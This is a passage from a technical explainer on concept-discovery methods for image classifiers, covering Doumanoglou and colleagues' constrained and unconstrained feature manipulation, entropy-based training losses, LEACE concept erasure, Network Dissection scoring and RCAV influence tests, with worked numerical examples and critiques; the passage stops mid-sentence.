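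This supports subsampling in real networks. The agreement is far above chance, since two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, but a cosine similarity of 0.7 is still an angle of about 45 degrees. The test also shares a weakness with the signal vectors. If adding car-like patterns to a picture also adds wheels, the dreaming direction will include wheels, and it will agree with a signal vector that includes them for the same reason.

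## Constrained and unconstrained feature manipulation

The clustering losses and the filter–signal orthogonality loss depend only on the activations, so they can't ensure that the network uses the directions. For the remaining term in the training problem, $\mathcal{L}^{ur}$, the method shifts the patch embeddings of an image, runs the later layers on the result, and uses the new prediction to adjust the directions.

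The hard part is deciding what the new prediction should be. If we knew that beds count in favour of "bedroom", we could require the bedroom score to fall when we remove the bed. But the method doesn't name its concepts or list the classes they support, and the absence of a concept can also be evidence. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore consider only how uncertain the prediction is, measured by the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ of the class probabilities. The sparsity loss computes the same quantity for the detectors' shares. With the 365 scene classes of their ResNet18, the entropy is highest, at about 8.5 bits, when all classes are equally likely.

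### Removing only the concepts that are present

Doumanoglou and colleagues first used entropy this way in Concept Basis Extraction, their 2024 extension of UIBE. They reasoned that if a network recognises a park by its people, trees and benches, weakening those concepts in the activations should make its prediction highly uncertain.

Let $d_i = w_i^\top x - b_i$ be the distance of a reading above or below its threshold. The method changes each patch embedding to

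$$x' = x - \sum_i \sigma(5 d_i)\, d_i\, w_i$$

The factor $\sigma(5d_i)$ is almost 1 for a concept clearly above its threshold and almost 0 for one clearly below. If one reading is 2 above its threshold and another is 3 below, the move lowers the first by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. The moves along each filter can simply be summed because the filters have length one and are perpendicular, so a move along one doesn't affect the readings of the others. Training then favours filters and thresholds for which the prediction for the changed image has high entropy.

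This loss changed the kinds of concepts the method found. In ResNet18, the number of detectors that matched a scene rose from 117 to 258 out of 512, and the number of different scenes they matched rose from 110 to 135. Detectors for objects fell from 248 to 174. In a ResNet50 trained to recognise actions in video frames, detectors for actions rose from 140 to 1,082 out of 2,048. Doumanoglou and colleagues consider this shift plausible, since the first network classifies scenes and the second classifies actions. The shift also makes the concepts less useful as explanations, because knowing that a network detected a kitchen does little to explain why it classified the image as a kitchen.

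The rule for moving patches may have contributed to this. If no detector responds to an image, the method hardly changes the image, but the loss still penalizes a confident prediction. The prediction may be confident, for example, because a room with a table and no bed is probably a dining room. Adjusting the filters and thresholds can then lower the loss only if every image that the network classifies confidently activates at least one detector, and a detector for the class itself is an easy way to achieve that.

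### Moving every concept to its threshold

Uncertainty Region Alignment, the version in the later method, treats absent concepts like present ones. It moves every patch towards a point at which all detectors are undecided:

$$w_i^\top x' = b_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

The points that satisfy these equations form the detectors' uncertainty region. The network has an uncertainty region too, where its prediction has maximum entropy. The loss is

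$$\mathcal{L}^{ur} = -\mathbb{E}_{X'}\big[\mathcal{H}(f^{+}(X'))\big]$$

where $X'$ is the feature map after all its patches have moved and $f^{+}$ is the part of the network above the layer. The network's weights stay fixed. Only the filters, thresholds and signal vectors change, so training pulls the detectors' region towards the network's.

This kind of move adds concepts as well as removing them. If a patch's reading for a concept is 3 below the threshold, the patch gains 3 units of that concept. In a dining room image, the move therefore weakens the table concept and strengthens the bed concept until we can no longer tell from the activations which object is present.

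Doumanoglou and colleagues tested this change by putting the two-sided loss into Concept Basis Extraction and leaving everything else alone. These are the scores for agreement with labelled concepts:

| Network | Score | UIBE, no prediction loss | Present concepts only | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | total match | 60.9 | 69.4 | 67.3 |
| ResNet18 | diversity | 28.4 | 31.5 | 32.2 |
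| ResNet50 | total match | 124.7 | 131.7 | 158.8 |
| ResNet50 | diversity | 18.5 | 26.9 | 33.0 |

Moving all concepts was clearly better in ResNet50 and made little difference in ResNet18. The ResNet18 comparison slightly favours the older loss, because Doumanoglou and colleagues had tuned that loss's weight on ResNet18.

### Ambiguous concepts and uncertain predictions

The loss is based on the premise that the network's prediction should be uncertain when the information about concepts is ambiguous, which Doumanoglou and colleagues call a hypothesis. We can work out what this premise means for a network with only pooling and a linear head above the layer.

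The entropy is at its maximum when all logits are equal. Pooling takes an average, so if every patch sits on the thresholds, the pooled vector does too. The logits of classes $k$ and $j$ are then equal over the whole of the detectors' region exactly when

$$u_k - u_j = \sum_i c_i w_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i c_i b_i = t_j - t_k$$

for some numbers $c_i$. The equation on the left is about the filters. It means that they must cover everything the linear head uses to tell the two classes apart, which is a sensible thing to ask of a set of concepts. It doesn't require each concept to matter, since a filter with $c_i = 0$ for every pair of classes does no harm. ResNet18 has 364 independent differences between classes at most, so the 448 filters in the main experiments are enough to cover them.

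This also shows how the loss might steer filters away from distractors. If the network ignores a distractor, all the differences between class vectors are perpendicular to it. With exactly 364 filters, each filter would have to be a combination of those differences, so it would be perpendicular to the distractor too. With 448 filters, there are 84 spare dimensions and any filter can have a component in them, so the loss helps but can't guarantee that an individual filter is free of distractors.

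The equation on the right is harder to justify. It ties the thresholds to the offsets of the linear head, although a threshold is supposed to mark where a concept starts to be present. Suppose a network separates "coast" from "kitchen" by the amount of sea, and the difference between the two logits is $4z - 2$, where $z$ is the reading for sea. If $z = 1$ best separates the clusters of patches with and without sea, the difference at the threshold is 2, and the network gives "coast" a probability of 88 percent. The network and the detector are both working correctly, because even a little sea is strong evidence against a kitchen. To satisfy the premise, the threshold would have to drop to 0.5, where it might cut through a dense group of patches.

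Maximum entropy is also an odd target for a network with no evidence. A well-calibrated classifier would assign each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, and those frequencies are equal only if the dataset is balanced.

The moved images are also unlike real ones. Each of their 49 positions contains a borderline amount of all 448 concepts at once, whereas a real patch belongs to about 1.3 clusters. We can calculate a linear head's response to such an input exactly, but in VGG16 several nonlinear layers follow, and their response to activations unlike anything in training could be almost arbitrary.

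The synthetic experiment in the previous section doesn't test the premise, because the premise holds there almost by construction. Each of the three classes contained two of the three concepts, a symmetry that real classes don't have. Because of this symmetry, a classifier that treats the concepts alike should score all three classes equally when the concepts are present in equal, borderline amounts.

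The premise is best treated as a rough guide for the search, and training uses it that way. The loss has a weight of 0.25 in the objective and no required target, so the thresholds can stay where the clusters put them if the conflict is too great. The higher scores in the table show that the premise helps find labelled concepts, but not that networks are undecided wherever their concepts are.

### The shortest route

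The detectors' region usually contains many points, and the method has to choose where in it a patch should land. Unconstrained feature manipulation (UFM) takes the nearest point. Write the move as $x' = x - dx$, and let $W$ be the matrix with the filters as its columns. The problem is

$$\min_{dx} \lVert dx \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W^\top (x - dx) = b$$

Any part of $dx$ that is perpendicular to all the filters makes the move longer without changing a reading, so the shortest move has no such part. It must be a combination of filters, $dx = W\lambda$. Putting this into the constraint gives $W^\top W \lambda = W^\top x - b$. If the filters are linearly independent, we can solve for $\lambda$ and get

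$$dx = W (W^\top W)^{-1} (W^\top x - b) = (W^\top)^{+} (W^\top x - b)$$

The superscript $+$ stands for the pseudo-inverse. For a single filter, the formula becomes

$$dx = \frac{w^\top x - b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

This move is an orthogonal projection, because the patch moves at a right angle to the region it lands on. When the filters are perpendicular and have length one, $W^\top W$ is the identity matrix, and the move is the sum from Concept Basis Extraction without the factors $\sigma(5d_i)$. Unconstrained filters require the inverse of $W^\top W$, because moving along one filter changes the readings of others.

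Unconstrained feature manipulation (UFM) changes features along the same directions, called filters, that are used to read concepts from them. A filter points partly along the distractors it has to cancel, so a step along it changes those distractors too.

### The route along the signal vectors

Constrained feature manipulation (CFM) permits only combinations of the signal vectors. With these as the columns of a matrix $\hat S$, the move has the form $dx = \hat S v$, where $v$ holds one coefficient per concept. The patch still has to end on all the thresholds, so

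$$W^\top \hat S\, v = W^\top x - b$$

and therefore

$$v = (W^\top \hat S)^{+} (W^\top x - b), \qquad dx = \hat S\, (W^\top \hat S)^{+} (W^\top x - b)$$

The square matrix $W^\top \hat S$ has a simple meaning. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $w_i^\top \hat s_j$, the change in the reading of detector $i$ when the patch moves by one unit of concept $j$. The entries on the diagonal equal 1, because the covariance formula scales each signal vector that way. If every filter is also perpendicular to the signal vectors of all other concepts, the matrix is the identity, and the move becomes

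$$dx = \sum_i (w_i^\top x - b_i)\, \hat s_i$$

In this step, the filter–signal orthogonality loss lets each concept return to its threshold along its own signal vector, independently of the rest. Without the loss, the matrix inverse has to correct for the overlaps, and if the matrix is close to singular, the corrections can be large and have opposite signs.

The CFM move is an oblique projection, since the patch generally reaches the region at a slant. UFM is the special case of CFM in which the filters replace the signal vectors, so that $\hat S = W$. UFM takes the shortest route to the region, which is the right one when filters and encoding directions coincide.

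Doumanoglou and colleagues call their method of encoding–decoding direction pairs EDDP-U when it uses UFM. EDDP-C uses CFM and adds the orthogonality loss.

### Both routes in the two-dimensional example

The running example has the concept direction $s = (1, 0)$, the distractor direction $d = (1, 1)$ and the filter $w = (1, -1)$. The patch $x = (5, 2)$ contains 3 units of concept and 2 of distractor. The filter's reading is $w \cdot x = 3$, so it has to fall by 2 to reach the threshold $b = 1$.

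The filter has a squared length of 2, so UFM subtracts $\tfrac{2}{2}(1, -1) = (1, -1)$ and the patch becomes $(4, 3)$. Since $(4, 3) = 1\,(1, 0) + 3\,(1, 1)$, the concept coefficient falls from 3 to 1 as intended, but the distractor coefficient rises from 2 to 3.

CFM with the correct signal vector subtracts $2\,(1, 0)$, which moves the patch to $(3, 2)$. The patch now has 1 unit of the concept and still has 2 units of the distractor.

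Now suppose the signal vector is wrong and points along $(1, 0.5)$. A unit step along it changes the reading by only 0.5, so CFM has to subtract 4 units, or $(4, 2)$. This leaves the patch at $(1, 0)$, with 1 unit of concept and no distractor.

| Move | Patch afterwards | Concept | Distractor | Length of move | Logit of a class with vector $(0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | $(5, 2)$ | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
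| UFM | $(4, 3)$ | 1 | 3 | 1.41 | 3 |
| CFM, correct signal vector | $(3, 2)$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| CFM, signal vector $(1, 0.5)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0 | 4.47 | 0 |

The detector reads exactly 1 in each of the last three rows, so it can't distinguish them. The class in the last column uses only the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect, so removing the concept should leave its logit unchanged. Under UFM the logit rises by 1, so removing the concept appears to help the class. Under CFM with the correct signal vector, the logit doesn't change. With the wrong signal vector, it falls by 2, so the concept appears to support the class, and the error is twice as large as under UFM.

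When a signal vector is scaled so that one unit of it changes the reading by 1, it has the form $\hat s = s + c\,d$, where $c$ measures how much of the distractor it contains, and the move changes the distractor by $-2c$. UFM corresponds to $c = -0.5$, because $(0.5, -0.5) = (1, 0) - 0.5\,(1, 1)$. In this example, CFM therefore disturbs the distractor less than UFM as long as $c$ lies between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. The wrong vector, scaled to $(2, 1)$, has $c = 1$, which is outside this range.

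The vector $(2, 1)$ is the earlier estimate for the case where the concept and the distractor always rose together. So the constraint helps if the signal vectors are reasonably accurate, but it can do harm when the amounts of different concepts are strongly correlated within a cluster, as they may be for cars and wheels.

### The same choice in concept erasure

People who want to delete a concept from a network's activations face a similar choice of route. Belrose and colleagues, in *LEACE* (2023), looked for the smallest average change after which no linear classifier can predict a labelled concept better than a constant guess. They proved that a change achieves this exactly when it leaves no covariance between the activations and the label $t$. For a single label and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$, their solution simplifies to

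$$x' = x - \frac{f^\top (x - \mu)}{f^\top p}\; p, \qquad p = \operatorname{cov}[x, t], \quad f = \Sigma_x^{-1} p$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. The vector $p$ points along the pattern-CAV and $f$ along the filter-CAV without a penalty on large weights. The best eraser therefore reads with a filter and writes along a pattern, just like CFM with one detector whose threshold is its average reading. In the four-patch example, with the true amount of concept as the label, $p$ is $(1, 0)$ and $f$ is $(1, -1)$, and the average squared change is 1. Reading along $(1, 0)$ as well, which makes the projection orthogonal, would also erase the concept, but at an average squared change of 2.

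Earlier work on erasure assumed that an orthogonal projection is always the smallest change, because it finds the nearest point in a given subspace. *LEACE* shows that this assumption fails because erasure determines which direction must be removed, but not the subspace in which the results must lie. In Uncertainty Region Alignment, the detectors do determine where the results must lie, so UFM is the shortest move for every patch. The case for CFM must therefore depend on the other effects of the move, not on its length.

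Later work on erasure uses both oblique and orthogonal projections. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) uses an oblique projection that removes the covariance with an unwanted concept and keeps the covariance with the main task, much as CFM is meant to leave other content unchanged. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses only orthogonal projections and modifies the LEACE step to make it orthogonal as well.

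### Where the two routes affect a class differently

With a linear head, it's possible to say exactly which part of a prediction depends on the route. Split the difference between two class vectors into a part that the filters cover and a remainder $e$ that is perpendicular to every filter:

$$u_k - u_j = W c + e$$

If a move brings a patch exactly onto the thresholds, the difference between the two logits falls by an amount proportional to

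$$(u_k - u_j)^\top dx = c^\top (W^\top x - b) + e^\top dx$$

The term with $c$ depends only on the thresholds and the readings before the move, so it is the same for UFM and CFM. The term with $e$ is zero for UFM, which only moves along filters. For CFM it equals $e^\top \hat S v$, which is usually nonzero.

In the example, one class has the vector $(0, 1)$ and the comparison class has the zero vector. The filter covers the part $(-0.5, 0.5)$ of the first vector, leaving a remainder of $(0.5, 0.5)$. The covered part contributes $-1$ under both moves. The remainder contributes 0 under UFM and $+1$ under CFM with the correct signal vector, so the CFM total is 0, which is the concept's true effect.

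Unconstrained feature manipulation (UFM) leaves out any effect a concept has on the class scores outside the span of the filters. Constrained feature manipulation (CFM) includes this effect, so training can use the network's predictions to adjust the signal vectors as well as the filters and thresholds.

The two losses have the same perfect solution. If the pooled activations vary in every direction, the prediction can have maximum entropy for every image only if $e = 0$ for all pairs of classes, and then it makes no difference how the features are manipulated. The constraint can therefore change which directions training finds only if the match stays imperfect, which is likely because the clustering losses also influence the filters.

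### As many directions as channels

When $I = D$, the remainder $e$ is always zero, and the distinction between UFM and CFM disappears altogether. Suppose that $W$ and $\hat S$ are both invertible square matrices. UFM gives

$$x' = x - (W^\top)^{-1}(W^\top x - b) = (W^\top)^{-1} b$$

For CFM, the inverse of the product splits into $(W^\top \hat S)^{-1} = \hat S^{-1} (W^\top)^{-1}$, and so

$$x' = x - \hat S \hat S^{-1} (W^\top)^{-1} (W^\top x - b) = (W^\top)^{-1} b$$

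The signal vectors and $x$ cancel, so both moves send every patch of every image to the same point. This happens because $D$ independent equations in $D$ unknowns have a single solution. The constraint can change the move only when $I$ is smaller than $D$.

The example illustrates this when we treat the distractor as a second concept with the filter $(0, 1)$ and a threshold of 1. The only point on both thresholds is $(2, 1)$. UFM moves the patch $(5, 2)$ to that point. CFM does too, whether the first signal vector is the correct $(1, 0)$ or the wrong $(1, 0.5)$.

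The coefficients $v$ still depend on the signal vectors. With the correct vectors, the move removes 2 units of the first concept and 1 of the second, whereas with the wrong one it removes 4 units of the first and *adds* 1 of the second. The end point is the same, but an explanation based on each concept's share of the move would be quite different.

*Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives a parallel result for linear erasure with LEACE. When the matrix of covariances between the activations and the concept is invertible, the only map that removes all the covariance is the zero map, which sends every centred activation to the origin.

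Doumanoglou and colleagues ran both moves at $I = D$ without the orthogonality loss in five networks. The result for $I = D$ implies that the outcomes should have been nearly identical, but the total match was 2 to 10 percent lower with CFM in all five. In Inception-v3, precision dropped from 0.85 to 0.77, and the number of clusters per patch rose from 2.4 to 4.9.

In exact arithmetic, the choice between UFM and CFM can't have caused these differences. A likelier cause is the training schedule, because both versions begin with UFM, and CFM enters only in a final round, once there are filters from which to compute signal vectors. Rounding errors may also contribute, since $W^\top \hat S$ can be much closer to singular than $W$ alone. Comparing EDDP-U with EDDP-C can therefore show the constraint's effect only in sets with fewer directions than channels, not at $I = D$.

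### Partial steps and the activation function

In the experiments on trained networks, the patches don't travel all the way. Doumanoglou and colleagues got better results with a random fraction of the step:

$$x' = x - \kappa\, dx, \qquad \kappa \text{ between } 0.1 \text{ and } 0.5$$

After such a step, each reading is still at least half as far from its threshold as before. A detector that detected its concept before the step still detects it, but the loss is still minimized at maximum entropy.

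With a linear head, a partial step towards the thresholds generally can't make the classes equally probable. Take two classes whose logits differ by 4, so that the preferred class has a probability of 98 percent. If the filters and thresholds satisfy the premise perfectly, a step of 10 percent reduces the difference to 3.6, and a step of 50 percent reduces it to 2, where the probability is still 88 percent. Only the full step would bring it to 50 percent. In practice, the loss favours directions along which a modest move towards the thresholds lowers the network's confidence as much as possible. This is a weaker idea than matching two regions, but perhaps more reasonable, because the moved patches stay closer to activations that occur in real images.

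At $I = D$, partial steps keep the images distinct because each patch moves only part of the way to the common point. Both moves still give the same result, so the algebra above holds for any $\kappa$.

After the step, the method applies the layer's activation function to keep the values in the range that the next layer normally receives. With ReLU, this can undo part of the move. In the example, a patch with neither concept nor distractor is at $(0, 0)$. A full UFM step would move it to $(0.5, -0.5)$, where the reading is 1 as required. ReLU then sets the negative entry to zero, which lowers the reading to 0.5. CFM moves the same patch to $(1, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. CFM can have the same problem when the signal vector has negative entries.

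ReLU doesn't change a patch that has no negative entries, but EfficientNet's SiLU also changes positive values, turning 2 into 1.76, for example. Applying SiLU a second time would alter every patch, including those the manipulation hadn't changed, so some of the change in EfficientNet's prediction would have nothing to do with concepts.

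## How interpretability and influence are measured

Training with UFM and CFM gives different sets of filters and signal vectors. Comparing the sets requires scores for both kinds of direction. A filter is interpretable if the patches it selects show something a person would recognise. A signal vector is influential if the network's predictions change consistently when activations move along it.

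### Matching detectors to labels

Network Dissection is the procedure for which Bau and colleagues assembled Broden. It scores each channel on how well it outlines each labelled concept:

1. Run Broden's images through the network and find the threshold that the channel exceeds at 0.5 percent of all positions.
2. Enlarge the channel's coarse map to the size of the label masks and mark the pixels above the threshold.
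3. For each concept, compare the marked pixels $M$ with the labelled pixels $L$ over the whole dataset, using the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

The sums cover only images with labels in the concept's category, since an image without part labels can't be used to score part concepts. The channel takes the name of the concept with the highest IoU and counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

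Suppose a channel marks 100 pixels, the concept covers 150, and 50 pixels are in both. The union has 200 pixels, so the IoU is 0.25. Precision is 50 out of 100 and recall is 50 out of 150. The three numbers are always related by

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{precision}} + \frac{1}{\text{recall}} - 1$$

The cut-off of 0.04 is low. A detector with equal precision and recall passes it when both are just 7.7 percent. Bau and colleagues used it to count detectors in different networks, and they report that other cut-offs changed the counts but not the order of the networks. This supports using it to compare networks, but a single detector labelled "interpretable" may still match its concept poorly.

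The fixed 0.5 percent also limits which concepts a channel can match. If a concept covers more than about 12.5 percent of the pixels, a channel that marks 0.5 percent of them can't reach an IoU of 0.04, even if every marked pixel is correct.

Doumanoglou and colleagues use the same procedure to name their filters, but with the learned threshold $b$ instead of the fixed share. Single channels, NMF and PCA have no learned thresholds, so the researchers set each direction's threshold to select a chosen share of patches. They give this share as 0.5 percent for channels and NMF and 20 percent for PCA, although the overlap they report between PCA's detectors fits about 2 percent. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, so differences between methods on these two scores partly reflect their thresholds. The researchers also report average precision, which avoids this problem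 by averaging precision over all possible thresholds.

### Scoring a whole set

Two of the scores describe the clusters without using labels. Coverage is the share of patches that at least one detector selects. Redundancy is the average number of detectors that select a patch, which earlier sections called the number of clusters per patch. It equals the sum of the shares of patches that the individual detectors select. With 512 channels each selecting 0.5 percent of patches, redundancy must be 2.56 on the data used to set the thresholds, whatever the channels respond to. So for the baselines, redundancy mostly reflects the choice of threshold.

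The total match and diversity scores of earlier sections are called $S^1$ and $S^2$, where the superscripts are labels and not powers. Each detector gets its name from one part of the dataset, and its IoU for that name, $\phi_i$, comes from another part. For every cut-off $\xi$ between 0 and 1, $S^1$ counts the detectors with an IoU of at least $\xi$, and $S^2$ counts the different names among them. Integrating the counts over all cut-offs gives the scores:

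$$S^1 = \int_0^1 \#\{\text{detectors with } \phi_i \ge \xi\}\, d\xi, \qquad S^2 = \int_0^1 \#\{\text{names with some } \phi_i \ge \xi\}\, d\xi$$

Suppose two detectors are named "sky", with IoUs of 0.3 and 0.2, and a third is named "wheel", with an IoU of 0.1.

| Cut-off $\xi$ | Detectors that pass | Names that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
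| above 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the first three rows covers a width of 0.1, so $S^1 = 0.1 \times (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.6$ and $S^2 = 0.1 \times (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.4$. The integral for $S^1$ reduces to the sum of all the IoUs, and the integral for $S^2$ reduces to the sum of the best IoU for each name, here 0.3 for "sky" and 0.1 for "wheel".

Copying the best detector many times is an easy way to inflate $S^1$, but it leaves $S^2$ unchanged. Splitting a detector can lower $S^2$. For example, a detector that selects half of all sky patches and nothing else has an IoU of 0.5. If those patches are split evenly between two detectors, each has an IoU of 0.25, so $S^1$ is still 0.5 but $S^2$ falls to 0.25.

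Neither score uses the 0.04 cut-off, so a thousand detectors with an IoU of 0.03 would add 30 to $S^1$ even though none of them counts as interpretable. Because both scores also tend to grow with the number of directions, they are best compared between sets of the same size.

### Concepts without labels

A good detector can score badly if Broden has no label for the concept it detects. Bau and colleagues show a GoogLeNet channel that responds to both horses and dogs. A person might call it a detector for four-legged animals, but if it is labeled "horse" or "dog", many of its correct detections count as mistakes.

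Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore add a score that doesn't use Broden's labels. It relies on CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, which turns each image into a vector. For each detector, they take the 100 images with the most confident detections, cut out a rectangle around the concept in each, and compute the CLIP vectors $e_1, \dots, e_{100}$. The score is the average distance between two such vectors, averaged again over all detectors:

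$$\mathcal{M} = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\mathbb{E}_{k \ne l}\big[\lVert e_k^{(i)} - e_l^{(i)} \rVert\big]\Big]$$

A lower value means each detector's crops are more alike. Most reported values are between 6 and 8. The scale has no obvious point at which a detector becomes interpretable, so the values are mainly useful for comparing methods.

A detector for red things would probably score worse than a detector for cars, because it would select cars, flowers and jumpers, whose CLIP embeddings have little in common except colour. The score also uses only the 100 most confident images, so it can overstate how consistent a detector is. A detector could select only cars in those images but a mixture of vehicles near the threshold, and the signal vector depends on all the patches above the threshold.

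No people took part in the evaluation. Doumanoglou and colleagues argue that agreement with the Broden labels is still an indirect, large-scale form of human judgement, because people made and checked those labels. They also argue that CLIP is a reliable stand-in for human judges because it learned to connect images with human language.

Bau and colleagues tested whether people agree with the labels Network Dissection gives to channels. For each channel of an AlexNet trained on scenes, they showed people 15 image patches and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. They compared only channels for which people had already agreed on a description. In the fifth layer, people accepted 71 percent of Network Dissection's labels, compared with 91 percent of descriptions written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. Network Dissection did worse there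 because Broden, the dataset that supplies its labels, has few names for the simple patterns found in that layer.

So Doumanoglou and colleagues, who work in the last convolutional layer, can use labels there as a fair but clearly imperfect substitute for human judgments. For CLIP, they offer an argument but no comparison with human ratings. Zhang and colleagues had participants match concepts to example images, which shows that a direct test with people is practical.

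### Measuring influence on a class

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, proposed a test of influence called RCAV, for "robust concept activation vectors". Where TCAV uses the slope of a class's logit, RCAV takes an actual step and checks what happens to the class's probability. Pfau and colleagues stepped along filters. Doumanoglou and colleagues follow Pahde and colleagues' advice and step along encoding directions, for which they use the signal vectors. For a signal vector $\hat s$ and a class $k$, the test works as follows:

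1. Take an image of class $k$ and record the probability $p_k$ that the network gives to that class.
2. Add a step of length $\alpha$ along $\hat s$ to the patch embedding at every position, run the remaining layers, and record the change in $p_k$.
3. Repeat this for all the test images of the class. If a share $q$ of the changes are zero or positive, the sensitivity is $S = 2q - 1$.
4. Shuffle the labels that say which patches contain the concept, fit a new direction to the shuffled labels, and compute its sensitivity. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these noise directions whose sensitivity is at least as far from zero as that of $\hat s$.
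5. Divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which is called the Bonferroni correction. The direction has a significant influence on the class if its p-value is below the result.

If the probability rises in 90 of 100 images, the sensitivity is 0.8. A sensitivity of 1 means the step never lowers the probability, and $-1$ means it always does.

Three scores summarize a set of directions. Mean sensitivity, $\mathcal{I}^1$, is the average of $|S|$ over all directions and classes. The significant direction count, SDC, is the number of directions with a significant influence on at least one class. SCDP is the number of class–direction pairs in which the influence is significant, so a direction that significantly influences two classes adds two. Suppose one direction has sensitivities of 0.9 and $-0.7$ for two classes, both significant, and another has 0.1 and $-0.3$, neither significant.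 Then $\mathcal{I}^1$ is 0.5, SDC is 1 and SCDP is 2.

Pfau and colleagues checked the shuffling step on texture concepts and the class "great white shark" in GoogLeNet, a pair that seemed unrelated. They combined both ways of scoring sensitivity with three significance tests and measured how often an influence came out significant before correcting for multiple tests.

| Significance test | RCAV sensitivity | TCAV sensitivity |
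|---|---|---|
| shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |
| random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

The proposed explanation for the t-test's failure is that the noise directions' sensitivities don't follow a normal distribution and vary more than the test assumes. After the Bonferroni correction, the false-positive rate for RCAV with shuffled labels fell to zero. It isn't certain that GoogLeNet ignores texture when it recognises sharks, so some of the "false" positives may be real. Still, the large differences between the rows support using shuffled labels.

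### The sign of a change and its size

RCAV computes how much a class's probability changes but keeps only the sign. Suppose one direction raises the probability by 0.0001 in 99 of 100 images, and another raises it by 0.3 in 70 images and lowers it by 0.001 in the other 30. Their sensitivities are 0.98 and 0.4, so the direction with almost no effect gets the higher score. A direction that changed nothing would get the maximum score of 1, because the count includes changes of exactly zero.

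Doumanoglou and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, some seemingly irrelevant concepts with high sensitivities may have little impact. The sign does measure consistency, and it allows comparisons between classes with very different typical probabilities. But the second step already gives the average change, and reporting it next to the sensitivity would remove the ambiguity.

Counting signs can also make every direction in a late layer look influential, as it does for TCAV. Pfau and colleagues state that when the rest of the network is linear, the sensitivity always takes its largest possible value. This is true for logits, and for the probabilities of a network with two classes. With more classes it can fail. If a step changes the logit of each class $j$ by $\alpha a_j$, where $a_j = u_j^\top \hat s / \lVert \hat s \rVert$, the new probability of class $k$ is

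$$p_k' = \frac{p_k\, e^{\alpha a_k}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{\alpha a_j}}$$

Whether it rises depends on the other classes that the network considers likely for that image. Take three classes with $a_k = 1$, $a_A = 0$ and $a_B = 2$, and two images of class $k$:

| $p_k$, $p_A$ and $p_B$ before the step | $p_k$ after a step of 1 | $p_k$ after a step of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.69, 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 0.30, 0.01, 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.003 |

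The logit of class $k$ rises for both images at both step sizes. With a step of 1, the probability of class $k$ rises for one image and falls for the other, so the sensitivity is 0. With a step of 5, the probability falls for both, so the sensitivity is $-1$.

### One step length for every direction

The example also shows that the sensitivity can depend on the length of the step. As the step gets longer, the probability of the class with the largest $a_j$ approaches 1 in every image, and all other classes lose probability. Every sensitivity then approaches 1 or $-1$, and $\mathcal{I}^1$ approaches 1 for *any* direction with a unique largest $a_j$. A high mean sensitivity may therefore just mean that the step was long compared with the differences between the class vectors.

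Doumanoglou and colleagues use a step of 5 for every direction in all five networks. Since they add it at every position, the pooled vector also moves by 5. In a network with 49 positions, a step at a single position would have to be 245 to have the same effect on a linear head.

A common length is probably unfair, because concepts are unlikely to vary by similar amounts. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to predict several independent features of the same input, each through a separate output. The networks learned all the features well, so the features had equivalent roles in the output, but some accounted for much more of the variance in the activations. Features that were simpler or learned earlier usually accounted for more of the variance. In plain convolutional networks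 trained to predict the colour, texture and shape of an object, colour had the largest share in the pooling layer. In ResNets, shape had the largest share, although colour was still the easiest feature to learn.

Lampinen and colleagues pushed the activations of a small, fully connected network along the direction of each feature. The network's answer for the feature with little variance flipped after a much smaller push. If one concept's amount has a standard deviation of 10 along its direction and another's has a standard deviation of 1, a step of 5 is ordinary for the first and extreme for the second. It would be better to measure the step in standard deviations of each concept's amount.

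Pfau and colleagues found that step length made little difference in their tests, which supports using a fixed step. They ranked medical images by how much a change in contrast affected a cancer classifier, and RCAV put between 81 and 94 percent of pairs in the right order for steps from 0.1 to 100. But this test ranked images for a single concept, whereas $\mathcal{I}^1$ and the significance counts compare different directions. The classifier also had only two classes, so no third class could overtake the others in probability. Pfau and colleagues recommend choosing a length that changes probabilities by between 0.001 and 0.1, and a single length may not produce changes in that range in five different networks.

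### The number of shuffles

ResNet18, with 448 directions and 365 classes, has 163,520 pairs to test, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to about 0.0000003. Doumanoglou and colleagues use 100 noise directions per detector, so the smallest p-value above zero is 0.01. A pair therefore passes only if its p-value is exactly zero, meaning every noise direction has a weaker influence on the class than the tested direction.

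This test may let many pairs through by chance. A signal vector no different from its 100 noise directions would be the strongest of the 101 up to one time in 101. Over all the pairs, that could produce about 1,600 significant results without any real influence, and the counts in the main ResNet18 comparison range from 1,565 to 2,104. The number of chance results is probably lower, because ties count against the signal vector and are common when many sensitivities are exactly 1 or $-1$, but the counts aren't enough to work out how much lower.

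Pfau and colleagues used 500 shuffles for far fewer tests, and they warn that the number of shuffles has to grow with the number of tests. A check that needs less computation would be to treat one noise direction per detector as the signal vector and count how many pairs pass. Without such a check, SDC and SCDP are more useful for comparing methods within one network than as evidence that any particular direction matters.

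### Changing the image instead

RCAV's step can produce activations that no picture would cause. The alternative is to add or remove the concept in the picture itself and run the whole network. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept $C$ on the output $f$ for an image $X$ as

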